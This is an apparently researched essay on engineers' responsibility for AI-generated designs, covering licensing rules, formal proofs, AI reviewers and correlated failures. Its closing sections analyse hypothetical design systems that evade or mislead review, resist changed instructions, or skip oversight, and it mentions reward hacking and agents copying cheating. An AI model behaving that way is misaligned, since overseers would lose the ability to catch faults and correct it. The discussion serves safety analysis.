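Engineering already has a professional rule close to this view. In the United States, an engineer may seal a design, which means stamping it as a licensed professional, only after having had "responsible charge" of the work. The model law of the national council of licensing boards defines this as direct control and personal supervision. NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, and reviewing documents after others have prepared them does not count. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists the acts that show it, including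 setting the method of work and quality controls, reviewing calculations and correcting errors. Sealed designs are mostly for buildings, bridges, water systems and similar works.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, also known as Case 24-2, is a decision by the society's ethics board about an environmental engineer whose mentor had just retired. The engineer used AI to draft both a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory look. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and omitted safety features required by local regulations.

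The board considered the engineer competent and saw nothing unethical in using the drafting tool itself. The engineer's misconduct was sealing the plans without having kept responsible charge of the tool and its output. The board compared the AI to an intern and said an engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge what comes back, and understand it before accepting it. An earlier decision had allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design. Another had ruled against an engineer who began selling design services in an unfamiliar field, relying on a CD-ROM advertised with the words "never designed a highway before? No problem."

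Case 24-2 is a weak test of whether understanding is necessary, because a clerk might have caught both faults by taking measurements and checking them against the regulations. It is better evidence of what the board means by responsible charge. Taken literally, the position statement disqualifies anyone who receives a finished design from an AI system and then reviews it, however carefully. Yet the board found that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, although the software wrote the first draft, so setting the task and checking the result thoroughly was apparently enough involvement. The board still faulted the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations.

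Under European aviation rules, by contrast, the engineer who verifies the bracket's stress report must not have created the data in it. With human designers, the two rules fit together because one person takes charge of the work and another checks it independently. A company that hands the design to AI could still have an independent checker but no one in charge of the work, without breaking the independence rule.

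Licensing bodies also set different standards of understanding. North Carolina's licensing board has the strictest wording. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, accepts in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that engineers cannot inspect the internal logic of most tools built on language models. Engineers must therefore review the output more closely and verify it independently, and they should try the tool on problems with known answers. If these rules covered Princeton's wireless chips, the layouts would probably fail North Carolina's test, since engineers would struggle to reproduce them without the model. They might pass PEGNL's, because engineers can measure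 what a chip does.

Both bodies hold the engineer fully responsible, and few people in the profession seem to dispute that. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, clients, technology suppliers, insurers and lawyers, consultants and licensing bodies. Every group said that engineers remain responsible for the quality of what they deliver, though 21 interviews are too few to measure opinion across the profession. According to Cunha and colleagues, engineers remain responsible because AI tools cannot be moral or legal agents.

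A company can make an engineer responsible for a design that the engineer isn't able to judge. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for one possible result, in which a person with too little control over a system takes the blame when it fails.

### How much must the engineer understand?

Companies use design systems largely to save time, and understanding a design takes time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma in policing. When a narrow AI tool scores how likely two photographs are to show the same face, the officer still has the separate job of weighing that score against everything else known about the case, and need not check the tool's workings. A general-purpose model that writes an analysis of the evidence does the officer's own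 job. To find an error in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently. If the officer already knows it, the model was redundant, and if the officer has to work it out, the model hasn't saved the work it was supposed to save.

Relins and Birks conclude that general-purpose AI can deliver the promised automation only as far as people relax their oversight. The model's own explanation does not solve this problem, because it may be plausible but have little connection to how the model reached its answer. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence about how it behaves in police work.

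The dilemma is less severe for much of engineering, where checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. A program may try thousands of shapes before it finds a light bracket, but an analyst can check the strength of a plain one in an afternoon, and a test on a rig can check it again. A summary of witness statements can't be tested this way. The dilemma returns in validation, because a reviewer may have to think about the bracket's life as thoroughly as a designer would to notice that nobody considered parked aircraft.

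How much of the gain survives depends on how long understanding takes:

speed-up = time by hand ÷ (AI time + time to understand)

Beyond Aero's co-founder said that a medium-sized change to an aircraft takes an average of 17 days by hand. Suppose a design system does it in one. If an engineer then needs three days to understand the result, the work still goes about four times as fast. If the engineer needs 16 days, the system saves no time. As long as understanding takes three days, even an instantaneous system could make the work at most 17 ÷ 3, or about 5.7, times as fast. Beyond some point, then, a company gains more from designs that are easier to understand than from a faster system. North Carolina's rule is also less burdensome than it first appears, because engineers must be able to reproduce the output but don't have to do so every time. It is unclear whether they would keep that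 ability without regular practice.

Defenders of this view can also accept that the engineer doesn't have to understand everything. Zhu and colleagues argue that whether someone's understanding is adequate depends on who they are, what they need to understand and for what purpose. A person accountable for a decision needs the understanding that responsibility requires, along with access to the evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond. Several people can each hold part of the necessary knowledge, provided they can find one another and combine what they know.

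One plausible standard for understanding an engineering design is to know its function, its interfaces (where it meets other parts and what passes between them) and its failure modes (how it can fail and what happens then). The bracket with forty struts might meet this standard although nobody can say what each strut is for. Its function is to hold the elevator's hinge. Its interfaces are the bolts, the hinge pin and the loads that pass through them, so an engineer who understands them knows which way is up and can catch the swapped sign. To study its failure modes, the engineer can delete each strut in turn from a computer model and check whether the rest still carry the load. This takes 40 simulations, and testing every pair takes another 780. If the remaining struts carry the load every time, the engineer could say that the bracket survives the loss of any two struts, which is more useful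 to the inspector who finds a crack than an account of how the optimiser works.

The standard is still demanding. Ginac's idea of a maintainer's theory includes failure modes and dependencies between components, and his fictional engineer was missing one such dependency. In a program of a million lines, failure modes and dependencies may be most of what there is to understand. The rain jacket is also a difficult case for the standard. An engineer could know that it keeps out rain, that it fastens at the front and that its seams may leak, and never ask about the coating. The standard covers the coating only if the interfaces include the wearer's body and the river downstream of the factory, and an engineer who thinks that broadly has gone well beyond the specification.

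Zhu and colleagues have tried their approach only on two hypothetical cases. They warn that finding an explanation clear, or feeling confident about it, is poor evidence of understanding. A company could check understanding more directly by asking the engineer to predict, before the rig test, where the bracket will break and at roughly what load.

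## The view that proofs and AI reviewers can do the checking

If engineers must understand every design, their pace limits what a company gains from a faster design system. Some researchers want to remove that limit by automating the checking too. People would approve the specification, software would check every design against it, and the engineer who signs off would review the resulting evidence instead of studying the design.

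Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but people's ability to verify it has not kept pace. Ammann expects the same gap to open in other fields of science and engineering, and hopes that a small team of people could steer and audit a much larger number of agents if the routine checking ran at machine speed. This hope is fairly reasonable, because the progress that makes AI better at designing ought to make it better at finding proofs and faults too, while human reading speed does not improve in the same way.

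### Proving that a braking rule is safe

Formal proof is the most rigorous kind of automated checking. Suppose, for example, a design system writes a program that brakes a car when a stationary obstacle is ahead.

An engineer, or an AI system whose work the engineer checks, begins with a model, which is a mathematical description of the car. In this model the obstacle is d metres away, the speed is v metres per second, and the brakes can take at most 8 metres per second off the speed each second. The car responds to the program's commands at once. To stop before the obstacle, it must slow down by at least

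safe deceleration = v² ÷ 2d

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 42 metres from the obstacle, that is about 4.8. The program aims to stop two metres short, so it commands

commanded deceleration = v² ÷ 2(d − 2)

which is 5 in this case. If the formula gives more than 8, or the obstacle is within two metres, the program commands 8.

Next the engineer writes down the property the program must have: whenever the brakes can stop the car in time (the safe deceleration is 8 or less), the program must command at least the safe deceleration.

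The proof has two cases. If the obstacle is within two metres, or the formula gives more than 8, the program commands 8, which is enough because the safe deceleration is at most 8. Otherwise, the program divides v² by 2(d − 2) instead of 2d. Dividing by a smaller positive number never gives a smaller result, so the command is again enough, and the property holds for every speed and distance. Without the special rule for short distances, the program would divide by zero at exactly two metres and the proof would fail there, but a million random tests might never include that distance.

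A second proof can show that the car does stop in time. If r is the safe deceleration and c the commanded one, then as the car moves, r changes at the rate

(v ÷ d) × (r − c)

Since c is never less than r, this rate is never positive. The safe deceleration therefore never rises above 8, and the brakes can always supply it.

Finally, the engineer or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program called a proof checker checks that every line follows from the model, or from earlier lines, by one of a fixed list of logical rules. If any step does not follow, it rejects the proof, however persuasive the accompanying explanation. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, contrast this with asking another language model for its opinion. A proof checker gives the same answer every time, and nobody has to rely on a language model's judgement.

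### Why a short checker is enough

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works.

The checker applies the same few rules to every line, so a longer proof takes more time to check but does not need a longer checker. The cores of some proof assistants (the programs people use to write and check proofs) are a few hundred lines long. Experts can read them in full, and a second team can write its own version as a cross-check. If a flight-control program has a million lines and its proof has a hundred million steps, nobody will read either, but the same small core can still check the proof. People still have to read the model and the property, and they need good reason to believe that the proof is about the program that will fly.

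The AI system that searches for the proof does not have to be trustworthy, since the checker rejects invalid proofs. Ammann extends this to certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as a system runs and so shows that the system stays stable. The safe deceleration in the braking example serves a similar purpose. For a neural network that controls a power grid, finding such a quantity by hand may be hopeless, but an AI system might be able to learn one.

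### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known proposal of this kind, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by David Dalrymple and others, covers AI systems in operation as well as their designs. It describes a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It can be incomplete, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The verifier provides assurance that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model".

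For the braking program, the world model might include wet roads, worn brakes and pedestrians who step out. The specification might require less than one collision per hundred million hours of driving. The verifier would calculate an upper limit on the collision rate and compare it with the specification. A company could apply the same method to its design system and release only designs that come with a valid guarantee.

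ARIA's programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, set out in 2024 to demonstrate this in safety-critical industries and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". The plan has changed twice. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled a funding round for specialised AI systems because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that the round would have chosen no winners. The agency moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof.

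In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page invited funding proposals until July 2026 on the question of which security-critical systems people can verify today. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

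The technical half of the original bet has so far done better than the political half, because AI could do the mathematical work sooner than the bet's backers expected. The firewall chosen is also relatively easy to model, because it handles packets of data in exactly defined formats. A model of its environment can be nearly complete, while nobody has a comparable model of a busy street. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge its results.

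### FORGE: sending AI-written code through proof tools

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have tried a more modest approach on robot software. In their system, FORGE, a language model writes ordinary Java and established proof tools check it. Models have been trained on far more Java than specialised proof languages, and companies already have the tools to work with it.

People start by writing numbered requirements, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes a Java controller to meet them. FORGE then converts the code into a state machine, which describes the controller's modes and the conditions for moving between them. It prepares versions of the state machine for three proof tools. Dafny checks individual moves, for example that the controller enters collision-avoidance mode when the condition for doing so holds. FDR4 looks for situations in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever. Isabelle checks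 that every mode has a way to continue and that certain facts about the controller stay true. When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction that names the relevant lines of Java, and the model tries again.

The team tested this on three controllers from published sources, for a small ground robot (221 lines of Java), an underwater vehicle (613) and a robot that searches for chemical leaks (618). All 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds, and the checking took at most about 15 minutes per run. When the model had only one attempt and no feedback, none of 30 runs passed. In another 15 runs, the model received feedback about compiling and converting the code but not the proof results. All 15 failed at least one proof tool's checks, which is good evidence that feedback from the proof tools made the difference.

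The result of 0 out of 30 is less bad than it sounds. Eleven of those programs did not compile, and all ten for the ground robot had errors because they used "clock", a reserved word. In another case Isabelle flagged a mode in which the robot had finished its job, which Wei and colleagues call benign. The experiment therefore shows that a model can quickly learn to satisfy the proof tools, but it gives much less evidence about how many dangerous faults the tools would catch.

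Some of the properties generated by an early version of FORGE were also trivially true (one was just the word "true"), so the tools passed them without proving anything. An engineer who saw only that the checks had passed would not have noticed the problem. The team rewrote the templates and added an automatic search for empty proofs.

FORGE reduces what people have to read, since developers never need to look at the formal models. But people still have to write the requirements, 81 of them for the chemical detector, which the team calls a non-trivial effort. Nobody has yet proved that the extracted state machine means the same as the Java code it came from. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the output as evidence for an engineer to review and trace, and as a step toward certification, which would still require tool qualification, among other things. The controllers are also small compared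 with the software in an aircraft.

### What a proof leaves out

Critics of the proof-based approach point out that the model can differ from the real system. The braking model assumes that the brakes respond at once, but suppose the real ones take 0.3 seconds. At 20 metres per second and 25 metres from the obstacle, the safe deceleration is exactly 8 metres per second squared, and the program correctly commands it. Although the proof is correct, the car travels six metres before the brakes respond and hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

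The property can be wrong too. The simplest program that satisfies the braking property commands 8 all the time, even on an empty road, because 8 is never less than the safe deceleration. The engineer needs another property to forbid needless braking. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to reward hack than a set of tests, because the AI must show that its code is correct in all cases. StrongDM's function that always returned "true", for example, could not have been proved to do what it was meant to do. But a design system can still exploit a property that leaves something out.

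*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that good predictions are not enough to show that a world model an AI system has learned from data is safe to use. Errors in the model's observations, memory or picture of how things change can lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when developers update it.

Supporters can answer much of this by having the model assume worse conditions. If it allows for any brake delay up to half a second and any grip down to a quarter of normal, the proof will succeed only for a program that brakes earlier, and it will then cover every car within those limits. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. It would not have helped the parked aircraft, because nobody had included gusts from behind.

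Ammann accepts that in this approach trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme funds tools that help people audit these by exposing hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Ammann also wants software that compares the system's behaviour in operation with the model's predictions. In the car, such a monitor might detect during an ordinary stop that the brakes respond late, well before an emergency.

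I think this would be a large gain even if it went no further, because a few pages of assumptions are far easier to read than a million lines of code. But the remaining work is mostly validation, where the most serious omissions occur.

### AI reviewers in place of human ones

Many designs have no formal model, and it would be hard to state a rain jacket's harm to rivers as a theorem. An AI reviewer can examine such designs much as a person would, by reading them and raising objections. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from software.

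Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective test of this reviewer. If it had checked every change, it would have flagged about one in three of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, while there was still time to fix them.

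These bugs had survived whatever checks existed at the time, so catching a third of them is a real improvement, though about two thirds would still have got through. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, and a warning prevents an incident only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the faulty code, so the test mostly shows how well Claude finds human mistakes. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and it may be worse at noticing the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

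False alarms matter a lot in practice. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital chips. Each pair had one correct module and one with a bug. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

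Suppose a company has 1,000 modules, of which 50 are faulty, and its reviewer catches 48 of those. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the correct modules, engineers have 19 false alarms to deal with, and most rejections are justified. If it wrongly rejects 59%, they have about 560 false alarms, and only one rejection in thirteen points to a real fault. Engineers who find nothing wrong that often will probably stop looking carefully.

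If an AI reviewer also repairs the code it rejects, a false alarm can make it break a correct program. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses "overcorrection" for the tendency to find fault with code that meets its requirements. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore judges a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, counting both the bugs the reviewer fixes and those it introduces. This is a better measure than whether the reviewer's comments sound plausible.

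### Critique and debate

AI reviewers can also assist human reviewers instead of replacing them. In critique, an AI system lists possible faults and a person decides which are real. This can save a lot of time, because confirming that an axis points the wrong way is much easier than noticing it among forty pages of calculations.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI critics that review code. The critics found more bugs than human contractors did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

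Debate adds a second AI system that argues against the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the theory that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. One system might argue that the tailplane bracket is strong enough, and the other that it is not. The second could point to the load calculation, then to one line of it, and finally to a single plus sign. The judge then only has to compare that sign with the specification.

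Khan, Hughes and colleagues tried this with reading comprehension in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges could not see the story, but the debaters could quote from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The models in both experiments are now old, and neither experiment involved a physical design. A debater can settle a dispute about a story by quoting it, but a quotation won't settle a disagreement between engineers about how metal will behave after twenty years.

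Both methods also depend on some AI system noticing the fault. If the opponent misses the same error as the designer, it won't point out the plus sign to the judge.

### Whether reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty designs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same design only 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second adds nothing, and together they still miss 10%. In between,

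joint miss rate = p² + correlation × p(1 − p)

where p is the rate at which each reviewer misses faults. A correlation of 0.39, which is roughly what one recent experiment on AI judges found, gives 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%. Out of 1,000 faulty designs, 45 would get past both reviewers instead of 10.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers from the same model family as the designer are likely to be near the bad end of this range, because the two share training data and training goals. It adds that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself, so if the code does the wrong thing consistently, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with.

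The classic evidence on shared mistakes comes from human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the idea that a computer could run several separately written programs and take the majority answer. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. They were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

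Six of the programs never failed in a million further tests, and most of the others failed less than once in a thousand tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Several students made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The specification was clear on these matters, so Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

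Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that voting might be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the same specification. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs then failed together on 429 of a million tests, against about 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle through all three, which can be much larger than necessary when the points are nearly in line.

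Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It removed the mistakes that individual programs made, but the remaining failures seem to come almost entirely from one mistake that many programs shared. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests, then 31% of all possible groups of three contain at least two of them, which gives an average of 131 failures per group.

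Other measurements give similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs by 12 models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, that share was 24%. Prompting the model differently made little difference, and failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, where a second opinion would be most valuable. No combination beat the best single model. Many of the models were small or are now out of date, so the exact figures may not hold for today's best models.

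The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would carry the same information:

effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. The result might therefore be different for engineering faults with a clear answer.

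A company can regain some independence by choosing its reviewers carefully. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran 900 review sessions and found that one review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model together found more faults than two by the original model. Different models that were small and cheap offered no advantage over the original. Restarting the original model without the conversation in which it wrote the work had no significant effect. Reviewers also need to work separately, since agents that communicate can copy one another's cheating.

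A different kind of check may help more than extra opinions. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven AI judges scored proposed solutions, and the experimenters replaced one judge with the result of a separate verification procedure. The panel became more accurate, by more than ten percentage points where the vote had been four to three. One vote cannot change a lopsided result, so a company using this method can save money by skipping the extra check when the judges largely agree. But a fault that every reviewer misses also produces a unanimous vote. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time. A company that sends only disputed designs to an engineer or a test rig would never examine those cases.

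## Whether a design system would have reason to avoid review

If a design system does better when its mistakes get through review, the faults in its designs will tend to be the ones its reviewers are bad at finding. This makes review harder than it would be if the system gained nothing from its mistakes, whether the reviewers are proof tools, other AI systems or engineers.

Some theorists think almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to avoid review. Others think engineers can get designs from systems with no stake in what anyone builds, or that people can stay in control of machines far more able than they are. Still others think companies will drop review to meet their schedules, whatever their machines are like. In this debate, a system has a reason to avoid review if avoiding it leads to a better result by whatever measure the system uses to choose its actions. The system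 need not be conscious or resent anybody. These arguments are theoretical and apply to both code and aircraft parts. Only experiments can show how current models behave when a check blocks their progress.

### The argument that almost any goal is enough

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so plans in which that happens score very low and the robot has a reason to prevent it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that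 his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this argument, but that some people in his audiences have angrily disputed it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave a more careful version, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals help with many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is staying in existence, provided that the final goal extends into the future. Another is keeping the final goal unchanged, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because few people would say they have a drive to file their tax return, even though filing it helps with many different life plans.

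Suppose a company tells a design system to deliver the lightest safe airframe by 1 June. The developers have the system score each plan on weight, calculated strength margins and delivery date. The system can predict how the company will respond, and it estimates a 30% chance that an engineer will send the design back, which would make it late. Any plan that lowers this chance without adding weight therefore scores higher.

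Suppose a design system scores higher when the engineer reviewing its work finds fewer faults. It can raise its score by designing a better airframe, which is what the company hoped for, but the score would rise just as much if the engineer became less likely to notice a fault. A more capable system will find more plans of both kinds and choose whichever scores best.

The same reasoning applies to changes in the instruction. In April the chief engineer may decide that mechanics need easier access to the tail, even if that makes the airframe heavier. This change counts as a loss under the existing score, so the system has a reason to keep the old instruction. Omohundro similarly expects the chess robot to resist being made to value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

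A system asked to design a safe airframe would still have reason to avoid careful review. If the company defined "safe" as approved by an engineer, skipping review would mean failing at the task. But the system would still score better with an engineer who approved everything quickly.

Bostrom adds that an agent of this kind may cooperate as long as cooperation serves its goal and stop when its situation changes. This weakens the case for trusting a design system on its track record, because good behavior under strict reviewers may not predict how the system behaves under hurried ones.

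Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires, and that what it pursues will conflict with human needs. *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, which reprints parts of the book's online supplement, has a discussion headed "'Intelligent' (Usually) Implies 'Incorrigible'". *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, grants that an AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

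The airframe example requires only that a system choose among plans by their predicted results and that those plans can extend to the reviewer, whether or not the system "wants" anything. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) denies that plans can extend that far, because an optimiser's goal has meaning only inside the search space that its developers defined. A chess program with more computing power would search more chess moves but never arrive at a plan to avoid being unplugged. This is right about the topology optimiser that shaped the bone-like bracket, which works only with a grid of cells and a list of loads. It is much less convincing for an agent that reads company documents, runs other software and writes to engineers, because its developers have included the office in its search space.

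Omohundro wanted developers to build systems with cooperative goals, and society to back this up with laws and enforcement. He identified something that developers have to counteract, but his argument does not show how difficult that is.

### Design as a bounded service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts the convergence thesis within its stated range but argues that most practical work falls outside it. He thinks of AI systems as providing services, and in a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), he described a service as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". A translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. More intelligence would improve the translation but would not give the system any use for power or a long life. Pursuing either would waste resources, so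 developers who optimise a system for its task will tend to remove such behaviour.

Drexler applies this to engineering design. He concedes that AI design systems match the classic template for dangerous AI, since a good one has to understand the world, make plans and discuss them with people. But he divides the work among components. One talks to the customer, and another turns the conversation into a formal specification. The core generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Further screening compares the results with competing designs before anyone builds anything. No component has the task of changing the world to suit a goal of its own, and human oversight is part of the work because the aim is to find out what people want. The Zhejiang group's system for wind-turbine foundations has roughly this structure.

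Bostrom had already argued that a limited goal may not be enough. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32. He noted that this holds only if acquiring them doesn't require the agent to give up anything that matters to it. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that "completing an assignment on time and budget isn't an open-ended objective", because optimising under a budget means using fewer resources. Drexler seems right about the endless checking. If every hour of computing counts against the score, the system stops testing when another test would lower the score more than it would raise it.

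A deadline removes most of a design system's reason to seek lasting power, but it leaves the reason to get this one design approved. A system whose objective covers nothing after 1 June still scores better if the engineer approves its airframe on 30 May, because that decision falls inside the task.

Drexler has a separate answer to this, which is to change what developers score. They can score a proposal by how good the outcome would be if people accepted it, leaving out the chance that they do. Suppose airframe A would be worth 8 if built, but looks so odd that engineers approve it only half the time. Airframe B would be worth 6, and they approve it 90% of the time. A system scored on results uses

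expected result = chance of approval × value if built

This gives 4 for A and 5.4 for B, so the system proposes B. It could also raise its score by making either design more persuasive. A system scored only on a design's value if built compares 8 with 6 and proposes A. It gains nothing by persuading anyone, because its score doesn't include the chance of approval.

Companies could adopt this idea now, but they would need a way to measure how valuable a design would be if built. If the measure comes from a simulator, the system can exploit whatever the simulator leaves out, such as the gust on a parked aircraft. If it comes from reviewers' ratings, the system is again being scored on approval. Drexler himself warns that competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

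In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) extends the argument to language models. Evolution selected animals for survival, but developers select models for performing tasks, and the training objective does not include a model's own survival. In his view, the convergence argument applies only to systems that act on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them. He accepts that self-preserving behaviour can arise in other ways, including reinforcement learning, imitation of the people in the training data and economic pressure. He considers these risks that developers can reduce through training, system design and governance.

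Drexler and Omohundro disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both think people could build either kind of system, and they disagree mainly about which kind people will get if they take no special care. Companies may also choose systems with looser limits than a bounded service. Beyond Aero's agents, for example, have something more like an ongoing job than a single task.

### Control without equal ability

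In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs and without matching its abilities.

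Engineering offers some support for this, since engineers can often check a design they could not have come up with themselves. The company also decides which programs the design system may run and which files it may change, and a motive to avoid review does little harm if the system cannot act on it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It also argues that gradual effects don't show AI to be an ordinary technology, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Programmers have already adopted AI quickly, so reviewers probably can't count on slow adoption to give them time. If a design system is far more capable than its reviewers, their control over it may depend on where their evidence comes from. A rig test gives the same result however clever the designer was, but a clever design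 system could mislead a reviewer who relies on its own explanation.

### The off-switch game as a review decision

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would choose to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it, or switch itself off. A design system can similarly release a design, submit it for review or scrap it.

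Suppose a design is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and the system cannot tell which. Scrapping it is worth 0. Releasing it without review is worth, on average,

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

A perfect reviewer approves every good design and rejects every bad one, so the bad ones are worth 0 instead of −50:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

A reviewer who approves every good design but misses half the bad ones lets through a bad design 5% of the time:

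0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 6.5

A system that values designs as the people do will therefore submit to either reviewer. It does so because the reviewer knows something it does not, and nobody has to force it. The reason disappears if the delay costs more than the review gains, which is 5 with the perfect reviewer and 2.5 with the other. As long as the reviewer never rejects a good design,

net gain = chance of a bad design × harm it does × share of bad designs caught − cost of delay

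False alarms reduce the gain further. If the reviewer who misses half the bad designs also rejects more than about 28% of the good ones, releasing every design unreviewed is better on average.

A reviewer who approves every design adds nothing, so even an hour's delay would be reason enough to skip the review. A reviewer who approves 70% of designs at random is worse, because the average value falls from 4 to 2.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person who presses an off switch at random to lightning. They also say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. By the same logic, if a company lets its human review deteriorate, even a well-meaning design system has a reason to skip it.

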